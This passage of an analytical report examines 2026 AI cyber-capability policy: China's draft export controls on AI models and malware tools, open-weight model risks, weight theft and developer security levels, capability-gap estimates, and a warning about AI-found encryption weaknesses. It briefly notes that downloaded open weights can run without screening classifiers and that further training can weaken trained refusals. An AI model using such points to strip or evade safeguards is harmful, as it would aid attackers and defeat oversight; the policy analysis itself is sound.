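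| Proposed treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Ban | Tools that use AI to write malicious code and disguise it from security software, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Ban | High-performance agents used in such sensitive systems; models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law |
| Licence | AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
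| Licence | The weights, source code and architecture of very large or "world-leading" models; models trained on "important data", the next category down |
| No control | Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper |

The ministries treated finding flaws more leniently than writing malware. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft would require a licence for vulnerability discovery rather than ban it, because both attackers and defenders use it and a ban would also hurt defenders. An exploit that a researcher writes to prove a flaw exists is harder to classify, because it is also attack code.

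### Which models count as world-leading

A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model meets any of three tests. The first is a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a detailed reading of the draft, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no released Chinese model would have met this test in October.

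The second test is 2 trillion parameters, or weights. It covers more Chinese models than the first because many of their developers save computing power with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion weights, uses 95 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, counting only the active weights, training takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the first threshold. If every weight worked on every token, training would take nearly six times that threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

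The third test is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking could be by overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the ministries did not say whose rankings count. A model could therefore need a licence because it is popular or unusually safe. The test would always cover some models, because there is always a top ten. But an older model would drop out when newer ones overtook it, as with the "state of the art" test in the White House framework.

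None of these tests measures hacking skill, unless officials choose a ranking based on it. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes into working exploits, but the model is below both size thresholds.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines two of the entries, so that a model would need a licence only if it were both large and trained on "important data". The law firms treat the entries as separate, so a large enough model would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

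### What would count as an export

The Chinese ministries took the opposite position from the United States on whether remote use of a model counts as an export, a question that had troubled American lawyers in June. The Ministry of Commerce told reporters in published answers that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The developer would not need a licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because they receive no such technology. Installing the model on servers abroad would be an export, but a Chinese developer that owns those servers could get an automatic licence.

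Foreigners, including hackers, could therefore still use hosted models with an ordinary account. Publishing weights would also remain easy, because the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, and developers could export them almost as soon as they report them. The draft would mainly restrict companies that want to sell their weights or training methods privately to buyers abroad.

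Only the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, developers have had to register exports of any listed technology beforehand, including exports already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases within a week, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites a social media account run by the state broadcaster. No other cases have been reported.

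The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. It was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), so neither the bans nor the licence requirements were in force. ChinaTalk points out that the delay gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, because weights that are already public will be exempt.

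### Safety, or protecting a lead

China's official explanation is close to the American one. A ministry spokesperson said that tools for generating malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if criminals or other non-state groups obtained them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

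Outside analysts mostly saw an industrial or strategic purpose in the draft ban. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, called it a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for key technologies. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 welcomed it as leverage against American chip controls. ChinaTalk concluded that the AI entries on frontier models and chip design mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber tools mainly protect state security.

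ChinaTalk's division is the most convincing reading, and the ministry's answers support it. Officials promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a malware generator can still do harm after a better one exists. The ban on malware tools still has a plausible safety purpose, since China's hospitals and power stations also have software flaws.

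### What four Chinese developers changed

Some developers had become more cautious by November, when Ding and Anderson described their releases for Bloomberg.

| Developer | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest edition of Qwen | Launched without publishing the weights |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions before release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Took a similar approach to Tencent's |
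| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned organisations of flaws before publishing the weights in August |

Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the draft ban, but the dates only partly support this. Z.ai acted two months before the ministries published anything. Tencent released Hy4 in November, after the draft, but developers usually have to plan changes to training well before launch. The draft also gives Alibaba little reason to withhold its weights, since publishing them would qualify for an automatic licence. A company that withholds its best model's weights can charge for access to the model, which is a sufficient reason to do so even without concern about hacking.

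The only developer they quote is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said models' cyber ability would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". He did not mention the draft. An official at China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the country intended to build security measures into AI development. Developers may have been responding to that general pressure, to the draft, or to the same evidence that worried Western governments.

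Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much offensive ability the changes removed. Ding and Anderson describe the offensive abilities as "scaled-down" and the defensive ones as improved, but give no test results. A useful test would compare a model with and without the change on the same hacking tasks. If the model's weights are public, testers would also have to retrain the changed version on hacking material, as an attacker could, and repeat the tasks.

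Removing material on cyber attacks from a model's training data may reduce its hacking ability only modestly. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, recommends this approach as a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but he told Bloomberg that no method removes the risk completely. If hacking skill comes with better coding and reasoning, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, much of that skill would remain after the texts about attacks were removed.

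### Why nobody can recall an open model

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. The developer does not see what those people ask the model.

They can also run it without the classifiers that screen a hosted model's conversations. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training can weaken them.

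The main remaining obstacle is hardware. When compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up a terabyte and needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone with a laptop can't run the largest models, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can easily rent the machines. Smaller open models need far less hardware.

In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. This is evidence of wide use, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or whether the hackers could have managed without the model. Withholding the model's weights might not have stopped them, since DeepSeek also offers a hosted service.

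### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that closed models led open ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is the best available measure of the gap. AISI looked at the scores of two leading Chinese open-weight models and calculated how long it had been since the best closed models performed at that level.

When progress is fast, a model a few months behind the leader can be much less capable. At AISI's February rate, the length of hacking tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about a third as long. The newest closed models had exceeded that trend, so the difference may have been larger.

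The estimate rests on only two models, and the next Chinese release could shorten the lag. Test tasks also lack some of the complications of real attacks, and a small difference in skill might matter much more on an actively defended network.

Attackers can rarely use the best closed models for hacking. Fable 5 routes cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced ones. If those safeguards hold, a criminal may get more help from an open model that is six months behind and has no working safeguards than from the newest hosted model. The gap between what attackers and trusted partners can use would then be the full four to seven months, but there would be no gap if the safeguards failed.

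Other forecasts are less precise but give similar timeframes. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either already has comparable capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Those assessments cover what Chinese developers and agencies can do, while AISI measured the capabilities of models anyone can download. In June the Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite the developers' restrictions, CyberScoop reported. The agencies cited no secret sources, so outsiders can't tell whether they knew more than AISI's published tests had already shown.

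American officials also believed that Chinese companies were catching up partly by copying American models. On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by AI companies based in China. If the agencies were right, selling public access to a hosted model helps competitors catch up. Limiting access to a few vetted partners makes distillation harder, which is a benefit largely separate from preventing hacking.

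### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights would give an attacker the newest model immediately. In June officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but a developer can end that kind of access by closing an account. A developer could not take back stolen weights, any more than it could published ones, and it might not know that they had been stolen.

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks a developer's defences on five levels, according to which attackers they could keep away from its model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations.

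Security assessments rate both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below, according to The Free Press Journal (2026), which cites a Financial Times report from early December. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below the level needed to stop China. The assessments are not public, so it is unclear which defences the companies lack.

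Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level of security. In response to the December report, the company said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and developers needed to keep cooperating. The Free Press Journal includes no reply from OpenAI.

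Rosen recommended isolating the companies' systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would slow research, and a model that serves customers over the internet can never be completely cut off from it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the developers should "be required to do a lot more". Her demand is reasonable if the government also treats their models as too dangerous for allied testers to see early. The June export controls did not make the weights harder to steal.

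No theft of a frontier model's weights from either company has become public. That is less reassuring about spy agencies, which would have good reason to keep a theft secret, than about criminal gangs trying to sell the weights.

### The encryption warning of 2 December

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American developers had recently disclosed AI discoveries affecting the security of some encryption currently in use.

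The agencies did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments trade publication. They also gave no deadlines or technical requirements. After studying the matter with the companies, they concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They still wanted government and industry to upgrade faster, because they expected such capabilities to be widely used, including by criminals and hostile states.

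The phrase "immediate and widespread" does not rule out a threat that is slower or affects only a few systems. The Free Press Journal went further than the agencies, saying the companies had developed software that can break certain encryption standards. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that experts interviewed by the Associated Press said current encryption was not broken. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and said he could not yet give all the details. The evidence for a serious discovery therefore consists of statements from agencies and companies that have seen it. They include competitors with little reason to exaggerate one another's results, but nobody outside the group can check the results.

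Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that unreleased Claude models had identified a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could use the method even against some encryption designed to resist such machines. Anthropic said that nobody could currently use the method in a practical attack. It is unclear whether this was among the discoveries the agencies had in mind.

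The NSA told agencies that run national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not move at once. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies endorsed the advice. It is still the best advice available, since the known weaknesses of older encryption are worse, but Anthropic's finding suggests that the replacements may need repairs too. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said AI might also help mathematicians find better protection.

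### What a few months can buy

For ordinary software flaws, restricting access delays open models by roughly as long as repairs take. Vendors take a median of 96 to 119 days to issue a fix, and Verizon's median for full patching is 43 days. Adding these medians gives a crude estimate of 140 to 160 days. If open models catch up after seven months, trusted partners who start scanning on the first day have some time to spare. If they catch up after four months, or about 120 days, many of the flaws those partners found would still be open. A partner that starts two months late would risk leaving flaws open in either case.

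Those months are also less useful if someone steals the model, because the thief gets it while the partners are still scanning. Defenders who do not know about the theft cannot plan for it. Better security at the developers would therefore protect the partners' head start more than a shorter list of partners would.

Encryption takes far longer to replace. Officials in the United States and elsewhere hope to finish moving to quantum-resistant methods by 2031, more than four years after the December warning, so a head start of four to seven months covers only a small part of that time. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a spy agency copied a diplomat's messages in 2026, upgrading the embassy's systems in 2028 would protect only later messages.

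Restricting access to a model may not contain a mathematical discovery it makes. To exploit a new software flaw, an attacker usually needs a capable model or a skilled person for each target, but a method for breaking a type of encryption might fit in a short paper and work against everyone who uses that encryption. Anyone who has the method no longer needs the model that found it. The agencies were therefore relying on keeping the discovery itself secret, which would work only until someone stole it from a developer or another model found it again. Secrecy also makes defense harder, because a bank that doesn't know which of its systems are affected can't replace those first.
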